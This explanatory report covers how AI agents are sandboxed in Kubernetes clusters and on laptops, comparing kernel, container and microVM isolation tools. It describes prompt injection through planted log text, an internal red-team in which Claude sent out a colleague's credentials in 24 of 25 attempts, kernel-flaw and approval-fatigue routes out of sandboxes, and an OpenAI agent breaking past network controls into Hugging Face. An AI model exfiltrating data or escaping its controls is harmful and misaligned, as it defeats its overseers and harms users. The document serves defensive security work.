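# Cloud isolation practices in local and on-device AI agent deployments

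## Where agents run and how a cloud cluster isolates them

An AI agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model, such as running commands or calling services. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a bug or finding out why a website has slowed down. The model chooses a tool and its inputs, and the program makes the call and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. This repeats until the model judges that it has met the goal.

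Many companies run agents in cloud data centres, on clusters that a platform team manages. Other agents run on the user's own laptop or workstation. In either place, the owner has reason to limit what the agent can read, write, run or reach. Any enforced limit of this kind is a sandbox. Cloud clusters combine several sandboxes, and personal machines offer some of the same limits in other forms.

### Why agents need so much access

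A coding agent needs access to the files of the project it works on. To compile and test the project, it needs a shell, the text interface developers use to start other programs. It also needs a network connection to download software packages and, in most products, to reach the model, which runs on the provider's servers.

The same access does damage when the model follows instructions from the wrong source. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a model does not reliably tell instructions from data, so an attacker can redirect an agent through text it reads in a log or a support ticket. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The loop makes the problem worse because the result of each tool call feeds into the choice of the next. Nobody can review the agent's behaviour beforehand as they would ordinary code, because the model chooses its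 tools at run time. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, so a single injection can outlast the task in which it arrived.

People run agents on their own machines largely because their source code, build tools and logins to company services are already there. A developer can also watch the agent edit a file and take over at any moment. Some users run the model on their own hardware as well, so that their documents don't have to go to a model provider. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents speed developers up but run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Without a sandbox, a local agent can open whatever its user can open, including files unrelated to the task.

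### Kernels, containers and two kinds of namespace

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and all other programs depend on it to open files, start processes and send data over the network. A container is a group of ordinary processes that can see only part of the machine. On Linux, the kernel limits what they see mainly through namespaces, which give a process its own view of files, processes or the network. Containers on the same machine normally share a kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can let a program escape its container and reach the host, the machine on which the container runs. Superuser, a magazine about open infrastructure, describes how an attacker can move from the host to other workloads and to the software that controls the cluster.

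A hypervisor separates programs at a lower level by dividing one machine's hardware among several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with a minimal kernel, light enough to start for a single task. An attacker inside a microVM who compromises its kernel must still get past the hypervisor.

An orchestrator places, configures and supervises programs across many machines. Kubernetes is the most widely used orchestrator. Its unit of work is the pod, which is one or more containers that run together on a single machine, called a node. People and programs change the cluster by sending requests to its API server.

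Kubernetes also has namespaces, but they are different. Each is a named division of the cluster to which administrators attach permissions and policies. Two pods in different Kubernetes namespaces can run on the same node and share its kernel. In *Running AI Workloads in Hardware-Isolated Sandboxes with k0s and Kata Containers*, a tutorial from the vendor Mirantis, Ramhit warns that nothing in a standard Kubernetes namespace stops a container escape from reaching every other workload on the node. Mirantis has a product to promote, but the warning is correct for any cluster with default settings.

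### One agent's path through a cluster

Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, published a reference architecture in October 2026 for agents that help operate Kubernetes clusters. Its premise is that "the model is not a security boundary". It assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every tool the agent calls and every argument it passes. The design therefore trusts the cluster's control software, the kernel and container runtime on each node, the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider. It does not trust the model, the agent's own process, anything the agent reads or any code it writes.

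The paper follows an alert about rising error rates in a shop's checkout service. A planner agent receives the task. It runs under its own service account, the identity Kubernetes gives to a program, rather than the default account that pods otherwise share. When it needs credentials, the platform issues short-lived ones that only the intended recipient accepts. This is called workload identity, and standards such as SPIFFE extend it across clusters. The planner's account maps to a cloud role that permits only calls to the model.

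A separate reader agent with read-only tools reads the logs and returns a summary, which the planner receives as quoted data. The planner does not read the logs itself because an attacker may have written part of them.

Both agents reach their tools through a gateway, which checks which agent is making the call, on whose behalf, which tool it is calling and with which arguments. The arguments matter because a tool that sets how many copies of a service run is harmless at most settings but causes an outage at zero. The gateway also stores a fingerprint of every tool's description when the tool is approved. If a supplier later changes the description, which the model reads as guidance, the gateway blocks the tool until someone has reviewed it.

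Suppose the planner now proposes to restart the service. Reads need no human approval, but a restart in production does, so the gateway holds the call. An engineer sees who requested it, the stated reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. The approval covers only that call and expires. Once the call is approved, a tool server restarts the service with credentials that the agent never receives and so cannot leak.

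The request still has to pass the API server. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions determine which kinds of object an account may read or change. Admission control then inspects the content of each requested change before the cluster accepts it. The paper's sample policy forbids agents from deleting workloads, scaling them to zero, or changing anything in the namespaces that hold the control software and the agents. The API server applies these rules to every request, so they hold even if an agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token.

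Code that the agent writes runs apart from the agent, in a sandbox that lasts for one session. Podala Narasimha offers a choice of two sandbox runtimes. gVisor puts a kernel-like program between the container and the host, so far fewer requests reach the host's kernel, but it slows down work that makes many such requests. Kata Containers gives each pod a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. The sample configuration also gives the sandbox a read-only system disk, no administrator rights, no identity token, one processor and one gibibyte of memory.

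All of this would leak if the pods could talk to the internet freely. The architecture blocks all outbound traffic by default, then lets the agent reach only the cluster's name service, the gateway and the model's address. The agent has no route to the API server, and sandboxes usually get no outside connection.

Each step, from the alert to the final change, goes into one linked record, and the API server keeps its own audit log. Monitoring software on the node ends any sandbox process that tries to open an identity token. A kill switch revokes the agent's identity, stops its pods, cuts their network and closes their gateway sessions. Revoking the identity alone should stop the agent's actions even if its pod keeps running, because the agent cannot act without that identity.

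The layers overlap on purpose. In one of the paper's worked examples, an attacker plants text in a log that tells any agent reading it to scale checkout to zero. The planner receives that text only as quoted data. If the model follows the instruction anyway, the gateway rejects the call, and if the gateway is misconfigured, the API server rejects it. Podala Narasimha counts these as three independent enforcement points. They are somewhat less independent than that, because the platform team probably writes both the gateway's policy and the admission rules. A harmful action the team didn't foresee will be missing from both.

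It is also not yet known how well the whole design works. The paper reports no measured attack-success or overhead figures, and its table matching threats to controls reflects the author's own judgement. It proposes experiments to measure attacks with each layer added alone, test whether the lower layers hold when the upper ones are switched off, and count how many approvals engineers have to handle. Some gaps would remain even if every layer worked. Everything in the agent's context goes to the model provider through the one external address that has to stay open. A restart that policy allows can still be the wrong decision, and gVisor, Kata and the policy engines can have flaws.

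The paper's finding that Amazon's Kubernetes service, EKS, lacked a managed sandbox runtime, unlike Google's and Microsoft's, is already out of date. Amazon Web Services released Nitro Sandboxes in November 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), one field in a pod's configuration now gives that pod its own microVM and kernel, at no extra charge. The limits include no direct access to graphics processors and at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. According to Vaughan-Nichols's *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (2026), the hypervisor that separates Amazon's customers from one another also enforces the boundary around each sandbox. EKS customers can therefore give each agent its own kernel, but pods that do not opt in still share a kernel.

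### The Agent Sandbox project

Kubernetes developed around services that run as many identical, replaceable copies. An agent is a single program with its own files and may sit idle for hours between bursts of work. Operators can approximate this setup by combining three standard Kubernetes objects for each agent, but the Kubernetes project calls that an operational nightmare at scale.

Kubernetes addresses this with Agent Sandbox, an open-source extension from its working group for applications. It adds a new kind of object, the Sandbox, which describes one pod with a fixed network name, storage that survives restarts, and controls to pause, resume and delete it. It can also keep a pool of sandboxes ready, because starting a new pod adds about a second, a delay that a person waiting for an agent notices. Google employees Royal and Hockin (2026) report in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available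 for everyone* that the company's managed version provides 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds.

Despite its name, Agent Sandbox is an orchestrator that leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor or Kata, according to Kubernetes' *Overview* of the project. Red Hat, which ships its own build, says that without Kata the workload runs directly on the node's kernel and Agent Sandbox is not a hardened security boundary. In the vendor's demonstration of one attack, malicious generated code breaks out of a standard container and reaches the cluster's secrets, but the same code stays inside the virtual machine when run with Kata.

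In Red Hat's version, the platform administrator chooses the runtime through a single field in a template, and developers can request sandboxes without needing to know the runtime. Admission control can enforce this choice. An example in the Kubernetes documentation rejects every sandbox that does not specify gVisor as its runtime. The cluster's usual permissions, network policies and quotas also apply to sandboxes.

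The software has matured quickly. Google previewed its managed service in November 2025, and Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox Subproject & Release v0.1.1* announced the project's version 0.1.1 in February 2026. According to the pre-release notes in Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.5.0rc1!*, the programming interface moved from alpha to beta, at first without a way to migrate existing objects. Google declared its service generally available on 20 May 2026. The project's installation instructions now use version 1.0.2, although the interface is still labelled beta. Podala Narasimha's October listing uses the alpha interface, so anyone copying it has to update it first.

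gVisor has changed hands in the meantime. Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, announced that Google had donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the body that also hosts Kubernetes.

### Four conditions for a guarantee

Take the rule that a sandbox may not reach the internet. A developer could write it into the agent's instructions, and the model would probably follow it most of the time. In a well-run cluster the rule amounts to a guarantee, because four conditions hold:

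- There is a technical boundary, which stops the traffic whatever the model decides.
- The enforcer is something the agent cannot alter. Here it is network software on the node, outside the pod.
- The author of the policy is someone other than the person running the agent. A platform team writes the rule, and a developer in a hurry cannot waive it.
- There is evidence that others can check, such as an audit log in a place where neither the agent nor its user can edit it.

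The conditions protect different people. The boundary and the enforcer matter against prompt injection, and those two alone can give good protection to a careful user who writes a personal policy. A separate policy author matters to an employer, customer or regulator, who needs to know that the limits stay in place when they become inconvenient. Evidence lets that outsider check this without relying on the user's word.

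Some cloud services go beyond logs. Nitro Sandboxes, for example, have a confidential mode with attestation, which is evidence that lets another party check which machine or program is making a request. Vaughan-Nichols writes that the workload must produce this evidence before it receives any secrets.

A cluster does not automatically meet the conditions. Agent Sandbox on an ordinary shared kernel can meet the last two and still have a weak boundary. The third is not met when the developer also administers the cluster. In an example related to the second, Podala Narasimha says the platform team should control the link between an agent's account and its cloud permissions, because an agent with write access to its own Kubernetes namespace could otherwise expand those permissions itself.

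The same four questions apply to every mechanism on a laptop, phone or edge device, and the answer will often differ from one condition to the next. For example, a personal machine can have a strong boundary but lack any evidence that an outsider would accept.

### Three deployment arrangements

The word "local" is confusing because an agent's program and its model can run in different places. A local agent is one whose program runs on the user's own machine, wherever its model runs. A fully local agent also runs its model on that machine.

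| Arrangement | Where the agent's program runs | Where the model runs | What leaves the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent | An operator's servers | The operator's or a provider's servers | The task, and any files the user uploads |
| Local agent with a hosted model | The user's machine | A provider's servers | Everything in the model's context, plus traffic from tools |
| Fully local agent | The user's machine | The user's machine | Traffic from tools, if there is any |

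A user whose agent relies on a hosted model cannot close the network completely, because the agent has to reach the model's address. This leaves the same gap as in the cluster, but the provider sees the requests and can log or refuse them. The owner of a fully local agent can disconnect it from the network if its tools work offline. No outside party then sees what the agent does, which protects privacy but leaves nobody else to notice when something goes wrong.

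Where an agent runs does not determine how strong its sandbox is. Docker, a company that makes container software, sells an agent sandbox in both a local and a cloud form. According to Docker's *Security model*, an agent on a laptop has full control inside a microVM, including administrator rights, but can reach nothing on the host except what the user shares, which by default is the current folder. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that the cloud form also uses microVMs and that developers can move work between the two with the same commands. Both forms therefore have the same kind of boundary, but Docker runs the host in the cloud form and the user runs it in the local one.

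How much containment an agent needs depends on its job. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Ashley Kingscote, writing as akingscote (2026), suggests that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents, while tests of a model's hacking ability need a system of controls and monitoring around the sandbox. This is one practitioner's judgement, and it does not address who can loosen the containment. On a laptop that no organisation manages, the person who starts the agent usually administers the host too, and so can change or remove every control on it.

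## Isolating files and processes under the machine's own kernel

An agent on a developer's laptop may change some code and then run the project's tests. Without a sandbox, those tests have the same access as the developer, because desktop systems decide access mainly by the account that owns a process.

Much of the code in a test run comes from third-party packages, which an attacker may have tampered with, and the model may have just written some of the tests. To confine all of this code without a virtual machine, the agent's program has the kernel start the test command with reduced rights. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that these limits then apply to every process the command starts. This arrangement is a shared-kernel sandbox, because the programs inside it use the host's kernel, as containers do.

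### Linux: namespaces, Landlock, seccomp and cgroups

Linux laptops have the same kernel features that container software uses, so most of a cluster's file and process isolation carries over directly. Local agents usually reach those features through bubblewrap, a small program that also isolates desktop applications installed with Flatpak. AkitaOnRails' *ai-jail* (2026) describes a tool that wraps any coding agent in bubblewrap. A command goes through these steps:

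1. Bubblewrap creates a user namespace, inside which it can do set-up work that normally needs administrator rights.
2. It creates further namespaces for processes, the machine's name and communication between programs. The tests get their own process list, which contains only the sandbox's processes.
3. It assembles a new file tree. System folders such as `/usr` and `/etc` appear read-only, and the temporary folder starts empty.
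4. It puts an empty folder where the home directory would be and adds back selected hidden settings folders. The folders that hold SSH keys, Amazon credentials and encryption keys never appear.
5. It adds the project folder with write access and starts the command.

The tests cannot open a file that is missing from this tree or detect that it exists. The protection depends on what the tool adds back. ai-jail makes several settings folders writable because agents need them, and leaves most other hidden folders readable, so a login token in an unlisted folder is still exposed. It also adds Docker's control socket if it finds one. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns that access to this socket amounts to access to the host. On a machine with Docker, the user must therefore disable the socket for AkitaOnRails's claim that ai-jail has no escape hatch to be true. A stricter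 lockdown mode disables the socket, makes the project read-only and cuts off network access.

Landlock, part of the Linux kernel since version 5.13, attaches access rules to a process without changing the file tree. A process can impose these rules on itself without administrator rights but cannot remove them afterwards. ai-jail uses Landlock on top of bubblewrap to block routes that the namespaces miss, such as certain tricks with links inside permitted folders.

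Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relied on Landlock to limit file access in December 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). It now uses bubblewrap and keeps Landlock as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a set of third-party notes on Codex's code, reports that the Landlock rules silently weaken on older kernels, so the agent starts with less isolation instead of stopping. OpenAI says Codex refuses some policies that the fallback cannot enforce.

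Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A filter can check which call a program makes and the numbers passed with it, but it cannot look up a file's name, so it suits a rule such as "open no network connections" better than "stay out of this folder". In Claude Code, an optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without this filter on WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, the sandbox does not stop a command from launching Windows programs on the host.

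None of these mechanisms prevents a faulty test from using up all the laptop's memory. On Linux, cgroups can do this by limiting the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs can use. In a cluster, the operator sets these limits in the pod's configuration. Bubblewrap does not set them, and Claude Code's sandbox covers only files and the network, so a developer who wants a memory limit has to add it separately, for instance through systemd, which manages cgroups on most Linux distributions. macOS has no cgroups, only cruder limits on single processes. Windows job objects are a closer equivalent because they can limit a whole group of processes.

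### macOS: rules over a shared view

macOS has no Linux namespaces. Its built-in Seatbelt framework filters access to the one view of the machine that all programs share. The agent's program writes a profile, a list of operations and paths to allow or deny, and the kernel checks each attempt against it. The tests may see the name of a forbidden folder, but they get an error when they try to read it.

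ai-jail's macOS profile starts by denying everything. It then allows reading across the whole disk, except in listed places such as the SSH folder, the keychains and the Mail folder. The same tool therefore gives different protection on the two systems. On Linux, a tax return in the Documents folder is absent from the sandbox, while on macOS the profile does not block it. AkitaOnRails calls the match between them approximate and adds that the macOS version cannot restrict the display or the graphics processor. Apple has also deprecated the command that applies these profiles, without offering a public replacement.

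A confined process with a shared view of the machine can also see other running applications. macOS programs can send each other commands called Apple Events, and a confined test could use them to make an unconfined application act on its behalf. Anthropic blocks Apple Events in Claude Code's sandbox by default and warns that allowing them completely removes the isolation of code execution.

### Windows: AppContainer and its limits

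AppContainer, a sandbox built into Windows, gives a program its own identity and a list of capabilities, such as internet access. The program can open a file only if the file's permissions allow both that identity and the user.

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Wiesen considered AppContainer, which offered a real boundary, but rejected it because Microsoft had designed it for applications whose needs are known in advance. A coding agent starts shells, compilers, package managers and whatever else the task requires. Wiesen also rejected Windows' integrity levels, which stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To let Codex write to a project this way, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as low-trust, which would also have let every other low-trust program on the machine write to it.

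OpenAI instead built its own Windows sandbox for Codex. Codex creates an extra identity that belongs to no person and adds it to a restricted list. When Codex runs a command, Windows allows a write only if both the account and at least one identity on that list have permission. Codex gives the extra identity write access to the project folder but denies it write access to the subfolders that hold Git's records and Codex's settings. The first version ran commands under the developer's account. The current version runs them under separate local accounts, mainly so that the Windows firewall can distinguish them from the developer's programs, and requires administrator approval during set-up.

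One Windows account normally cannot read another's home folder, but OpenAI gives the sandbox accounts that access because it expects Codex to read whatever the developer can. The separate accounts therefore do little to keep the developer's files private. The design is also slow to adjust, because Codex may have to rewrite permissions across a large project when the rules change. On macOS, it can generate a new profile instead.

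### The same test suite on each system

The table follows the test suite through ai-jail on Linux and macOS, Codex's current sandbox on Windows, and a standard Kubernetes pod.

| | Linux (ai-jail) | macOS (ai-jail) | Windows (Codex) | Kubernetes pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files the tests can read | System folders, the project and most hidden settings folders | Nearly the whole disk, except listed folders | Roughly what the developer can read | The container image and whatever the operator attaches |
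| Files they can change | The project, some settings folders and a private temporary folder | The project, some settings folders and the temporary folder | The project and any added folders, except protected subfolders | The container's own copy and any writable storage |
| Processes they can see | Only those in the sandbox | Others on the machine, as far as the profile allows | Others on the machine | Only those in the same container |
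| Processes they can signal or stop | Only those in the sandbox | Depends on the profile, which in ai-jail allows signals | Normally only those of the sandbox account | Only those in the same container |

The last row matters because test suites often start a helper, such as a small web server, and stop it when they finish. On Linux, a test that stops the wrong process can only stop one from its own run. On macOS, the profile needs a rule that limits signals to processes in the same sandbox to provide that protection.

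Local isolation on Linux comes closest to a pod's, but the local tool starts from a full personal machine and must exclude folders one by one. A pod's image contains only what somebody put into it, so the developer's home directory was never there. A pod's changes also disappear with it unless the operator has attached persistent storage, while a local agent edits the developer's real working copy. AkitaOnRails relies on Git to recover from unwanted edits. If the project has a remote copy that the agent cannot push to, the developer can restore everything already pushed there.

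### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

By default, sandboxed commands in both Claude Code and Codex can read the home directory. In Claude Code, they can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories. Credential files remain readable because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block. Claude Code's commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. According to Wiesen, Codex's commands can read files almost anywhere but write only within the project.

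Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI, but Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. Claude Code's sandbox also does not run on native Windows.

Builds need compilers, package caches and settings from all over a disk, so narrow read rules break them. Wide rules are dangerous when an instruction is hostile. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that mixed routine steps with an order to send out the colleague's cloud credentials. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The order came from the user, so safeguards in the model had little to detect. The company concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would have helped.

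Users of both products can tighten the defaults. Claude Code has a setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home directory and other places with user files, while keeping the project readable. OpenAI publishes an example profile for Codex that blocks access to the whole disk except the project and the few system folders that common tools need.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file-reading tool runs in Claude Code's own process and follows separate permission rules. If a developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, the built-in tool can still open it unless a permission rule also forbids that. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the kernel enforces the sandbox whatever a command does, while Claude Code itself evaluates the permission rules before a tool runs.

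Other agents also commonly enforce rules inside their own process. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on users' machines, and three similar programs. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed input, so an attacker who took over the part that handles messages would also control the part that restricts file access. The study left out coding agents because their environments are more tightly controlled, so its finding doesn't transfer directly to Claude Code or Codex, but it supports having the kernel enforce file access wherever possible.

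Exceptions also weaken the sandbox. Many test suites start a database in a Docker container, and Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. The developer can list the command as an exception or let Claude retry it outside the sandbox, but either way it runs with the developer's full access. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox. The developer can turn off both the retry and this fallback.

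These exceptions are relevant to the condition that the agent must not be able to alter the enforcer. The agent cannot change the kernel's rules for a running command. But Anthropic acknowledges that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply those rules to each command, and that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command unconfined. Such approvals are likely, given that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

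### Microsoft Execution Containers

A developer who wants the same limits on all three systems has to write them three times, in different terms. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is an open-source library that translates one policy for whichever system it runs on. The policy is a JSON file that lists the folders a program may read or change and specifies whether it may use the network, clipboard and display. One Microsoft example gives a short Python program read access to development tools and write access to temporary files, blocks outgoing traffic and sets a 30-second time limit.

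MXC uses bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and, on Windows 11, ProcessContainer, which builds on AppContainer. The Windows choice is surprising given Wiesen's verdict. MXC later added an audit mode that records what a trusted tool accesses and turns the record into a policy, which partly answers the objection that a coding agent cannot list its needs beforehand. Audit mode switches the sandbox off for that run, so it is no use for untrusted code, and it cannot account for tools the agent picks up later.

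The protection a shared format provides varies between systems, because each can enforce only what its own mechanism supports. In the June 2026 preview, Windows could not yet apply a list of forbidden paths. According to the personal note *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, it could by October, but the macOS version still could not filter traffic by host name or address. A developer who tests a policy on Linux therefore can't assume that a colleague's Mac will enforce all of it.

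Microsoft also warned in the preview that some generated policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Windows Blogs' *Microsoft Execution Containers* announced in October 2026 that MXC was generally available and described it as a boundary that the agent cannot widen for itself. According to the personal note, Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October and released the first stable version the next day.

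The note reports no change to the enforcement mechanisms when the warning disappeared, and still treats MXC as a guardrail against accidents. GitHub's Copilot agent uses MXC for local sandboxing, which GitHub calls lighter-weight isolation. The security firm Origin examined the preview's code in detail and documented how the isolation works, but not whether it withstands attack. General availability means Microsoft now supports the product, but it is not evidence of how well process isolation holds against a determined attacker.

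### Configuration that ran before the user agreed

The protection a sandbox gives also depends on who writes its settings. Coding agents read configuration files from the project folder so that a team can share them, which means that a project from a stranger comes with the stranger's configuration files.

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, and nothing in the folder should take effect until they agree. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that caused Claude Code to process input from the folder before the user had accepted the prompt. In the most direct case, the input was project settings, which can name commands for Claude Code to run automatically. A hostile project could therefore run code on a developer's machine even if the developer had only opened the project. Anthropic has not said how long each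 flaw was present.

The fix for all three flaws makes Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. The sandbox would not have contained these flaws, because Claude Code runs such automatic commands outside it, with the user's full access. The flaws arose because Claude Code acted on the configuration before the user agreed, not because the kernel's protections failed.

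Even after a user accepts the prompt, a trusted project may contain settings that loosen the sandbox. Until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after a user had turned it off in personal settings. Claude Code now keeps it off. It also stops sandboxed commands from editing its own configuration files, because a command that changed them might give itself more access in the next session.

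ai-jail takes the opposite approach. It keeps its policy in a file that developers can commit to the project, so that everyone who copies the project gets the same sandbox. AkitaOnRails presents this as an advantage, and within a team that trusts its members it is one. With an unfamiliar project, whoever wrote the file has also chosen which extra folders the sandbox opens. In a well-run cluster, the project's author has no such say, because the platform team sets the pod's limits and admission control rejects anything looser.

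### Why kernel flaws remain a way out

All these sandboxes rely on the kernel to enforce their rules, but the confined program also relies on that kernel to open files, start processes and reserve memory. Even a short test run makes thousands of these system calls. If one of them triggers a serious kernel bug, the program may gain the kernel's privileges. It can then bypass namespaces, Landlock rules and Seatbelt profiles, because the kernel stores them and can change them.

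The Linux flaw known as Dirty Pipe let an ordinary process change files that it had permission only to read, including files on read-only mounts. The flaw was present in released kernels from August 2020 until February 2022. During that time, even a correctly configured bubblewrap sandbox could not guarantee that its read-only files stayed unchanged.

Adding more mechanisms from the same kernel helps only partly. Landlock can catch a mistake in the namespace code, but an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass both. Seccomp makes the kernel harder to attack, because a program cannot exploit a flaw in a system call that the filter blocks. But a test suite needs so many system calls that the filter has to allow most of them.

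Bubblewrap's main convenience is that it works without administrator rights. It does this through user namespaces, which also let ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel that only administrators could otherwise use. Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces by default since version 24.04, so bubblewrap cannot build its sandbox there until the user adds an exception for it. Anthropic recommends an exception that covers only bubblewrap, not the commands inside the sandbox.

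An ordinary pod has the same weakness, but an attacker who escapes on a laptop reaches the developer's files and logged-in accounts instead of other workloads.

Anthropic reports that seccomp, gVisor and hypervisors have been dependable, while newer software it built itself has failed. None of the failures it describes in its products came from the kernel. For most users, an unnecessary sandbox exception or start-up steps that run in the wrong order are probably a more immediate danger than a kernel flaw. That may change as models get better at escaping sandboxes. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) cites research on this growing ability and recommends microVMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted external code.

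## Giving the agent a separate kernel in a local virtual machine

A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, called the guest kernel, separate from the laptop's. When a test suite inside the virtual machine opens a file or starts a process, the guest kernel handles the request.

Two pieces of software on the host keep the guest contained. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) explains that the hypervisor manages the processor's virtualisation features, which separate the guest's memory from the host's. The virtual machine monitor is an ordinary program that sets up the machine, gives it memory and imitates a few simple devices, such as a disk.

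Linux offers programs about 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them. Code in a container can make most of these calls to the host's kernel, while code in a microVM can reach only the guest kernel this way. To reach the host, code in a microVM must also exploit a flaw in the monitor's emulated devices or the processor's virtualisation features, and such flaws are rare.

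### Why a single-user laptop might need one

Cloud platforms use microVMs because one server runs agents for many customers. According to *Tide* (2026), a paper on microVM memory, each agent on these platforms gets its own microVM, which holds the agent's program, its working files and every tool it starts.

A laptop usually isn't shared with other customers, so *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* treats kernel attacks as a secondary concern there. The main danger it describes is a helpful but careless agent that reads SSH keys or writes outside the project. The operating system's own access rules can block both actions.

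Long (2026), in *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup*, reaches a different conclusion. Long runs Claude Code with every permission prompt switched off and worries most about kernel exploits. An attacker who used one to enter Long's user account could record keystrokes and steal the password manager's vault. The most likely route is a tampered software package, which can work without fooling the model once the agent installs it. The case for a second kernel therefore gets stronger as an agent installs and runs more unfamiliar code.

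Most computers already have a hypervisor that can run a local virtual machine. Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor for its agent sandboxes, and it runs on Hypervisor.framework on macOS, Windows Hypervisor Platform on Windows and KVM on Linux. The boundary used in the cloud therefore works on a laptop with little change. However, people who work alongside an agent want to share folders, logins, a clipboard and a browser with it, and each of these needs a connection through the boundary.

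### How SideKernel works

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs with Apple's own processors. The design treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox. It makes no difference whether an attacker has redirected the agent or the model has made a mistake. A session starts as follows:

1. The developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder. SideKernel's monitor creates a new microVM through Apple's Virtualization framework, the part of macOS that lets programs run virtual machines.
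2. The microVM boots a small, ready-made Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project and an Ubuntu system disk. SideKernel pins both to known fingerprints.
3. A small program written in Rust starts before anything else in the guest. It attaches the project folder through VirtioFS, a system for sharing a host's files with a virtual machine.
4. The same program gives the developer a terminal. It exchanges data with the host over virtual sockets, which connect a guest directly to its host without using a network.
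5. The developer starts Claude Code, which already has the developer's plugins and skills because SideKernel copied them in before the machine booted. A credential proxy on the host adds the login to Claude's requests.

The agent can request a file from elsewhere on the Mac by running a command inside the guest. The guest receives the file only after the user approves the request in a window on the host.

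Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. The south boundary faces the host and protects the Mac's running system and all files outside the project. The north boundary faces every other machine, including those on the internet. It should stop the agent from sending the project's files away and from attacking outsiders.

The hypervisor strengthens only the boundary between the virtual machine and the host. An agent in a flawless virtual machine can still upload the whole project if it has an open network connection. Prasakis cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent system exploited a chain of flaws to get past its network controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

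SideKernel's network control is a crude switch that blocks all outside traffic except requests to Claude's address. The agent needs the user's approval to turn it off. The user cannot allow other specific addresses, so a developer who needs one package site has to open access to the whole internet. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a stricter design for Linux. Its microVM has no network card, and every outgoing connection goes through a virtual socket to a program on the host that decides whether to allow it.

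The argument for SideKernel's security is based on this architecture. Nobody has formally reviewed the code, and Prasakis tested it on only two generations of Apple processor and one version of macOS. Developers cannot test native Mac applications in the guest because it runs Linux.

### Comparing local microVM tools

Prasakis compared SideKernel with other tools that run on a Mac, use a microVM and give the user a terminal for a coding agent. Five of 21 other sandboxes qualified, but one, VibeBox, would not work on either of two Macs, which left four. The comparison used 23 tests, which came from a user survey about what makes sandboxes awkward. A tool passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task.

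| Tool | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setting up and keeping an environment (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis built one of the two winners, chose the tests and carried them out. The paper acknowledges this bias and tries to limit it with pass criteria fixed in advance. It also warns that the total gives every test the same weight. SideKernel gained its lead in file sharing partly by supporting copy and paste, but it failed the tests for a network allowlist and a log of the sites the agent contacts, which matter much more for security.

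None of the tests measures resistance to attack. Several add a point for a connection between guest and host, such as a forwarded port or a shared clipboard, so a higher score can mean a malicious agent has more ways to affect the host.

The scores are also becoming outdated. Docker Sandboxes failed both clipboard tests but would probably pass them today, because Docker's *Isolation layers* now describes a way for a sandbox to write text to the host's clipboard and an optional way to read images from it.

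Docker Sandboxes also avoids the exception that Claude Code's sandbox needs for tests that use containers, because each microVM has its own copy of Docker's container engine. The agent can start as many containers as the tests need, and they all stay in the guest.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine and its redesign

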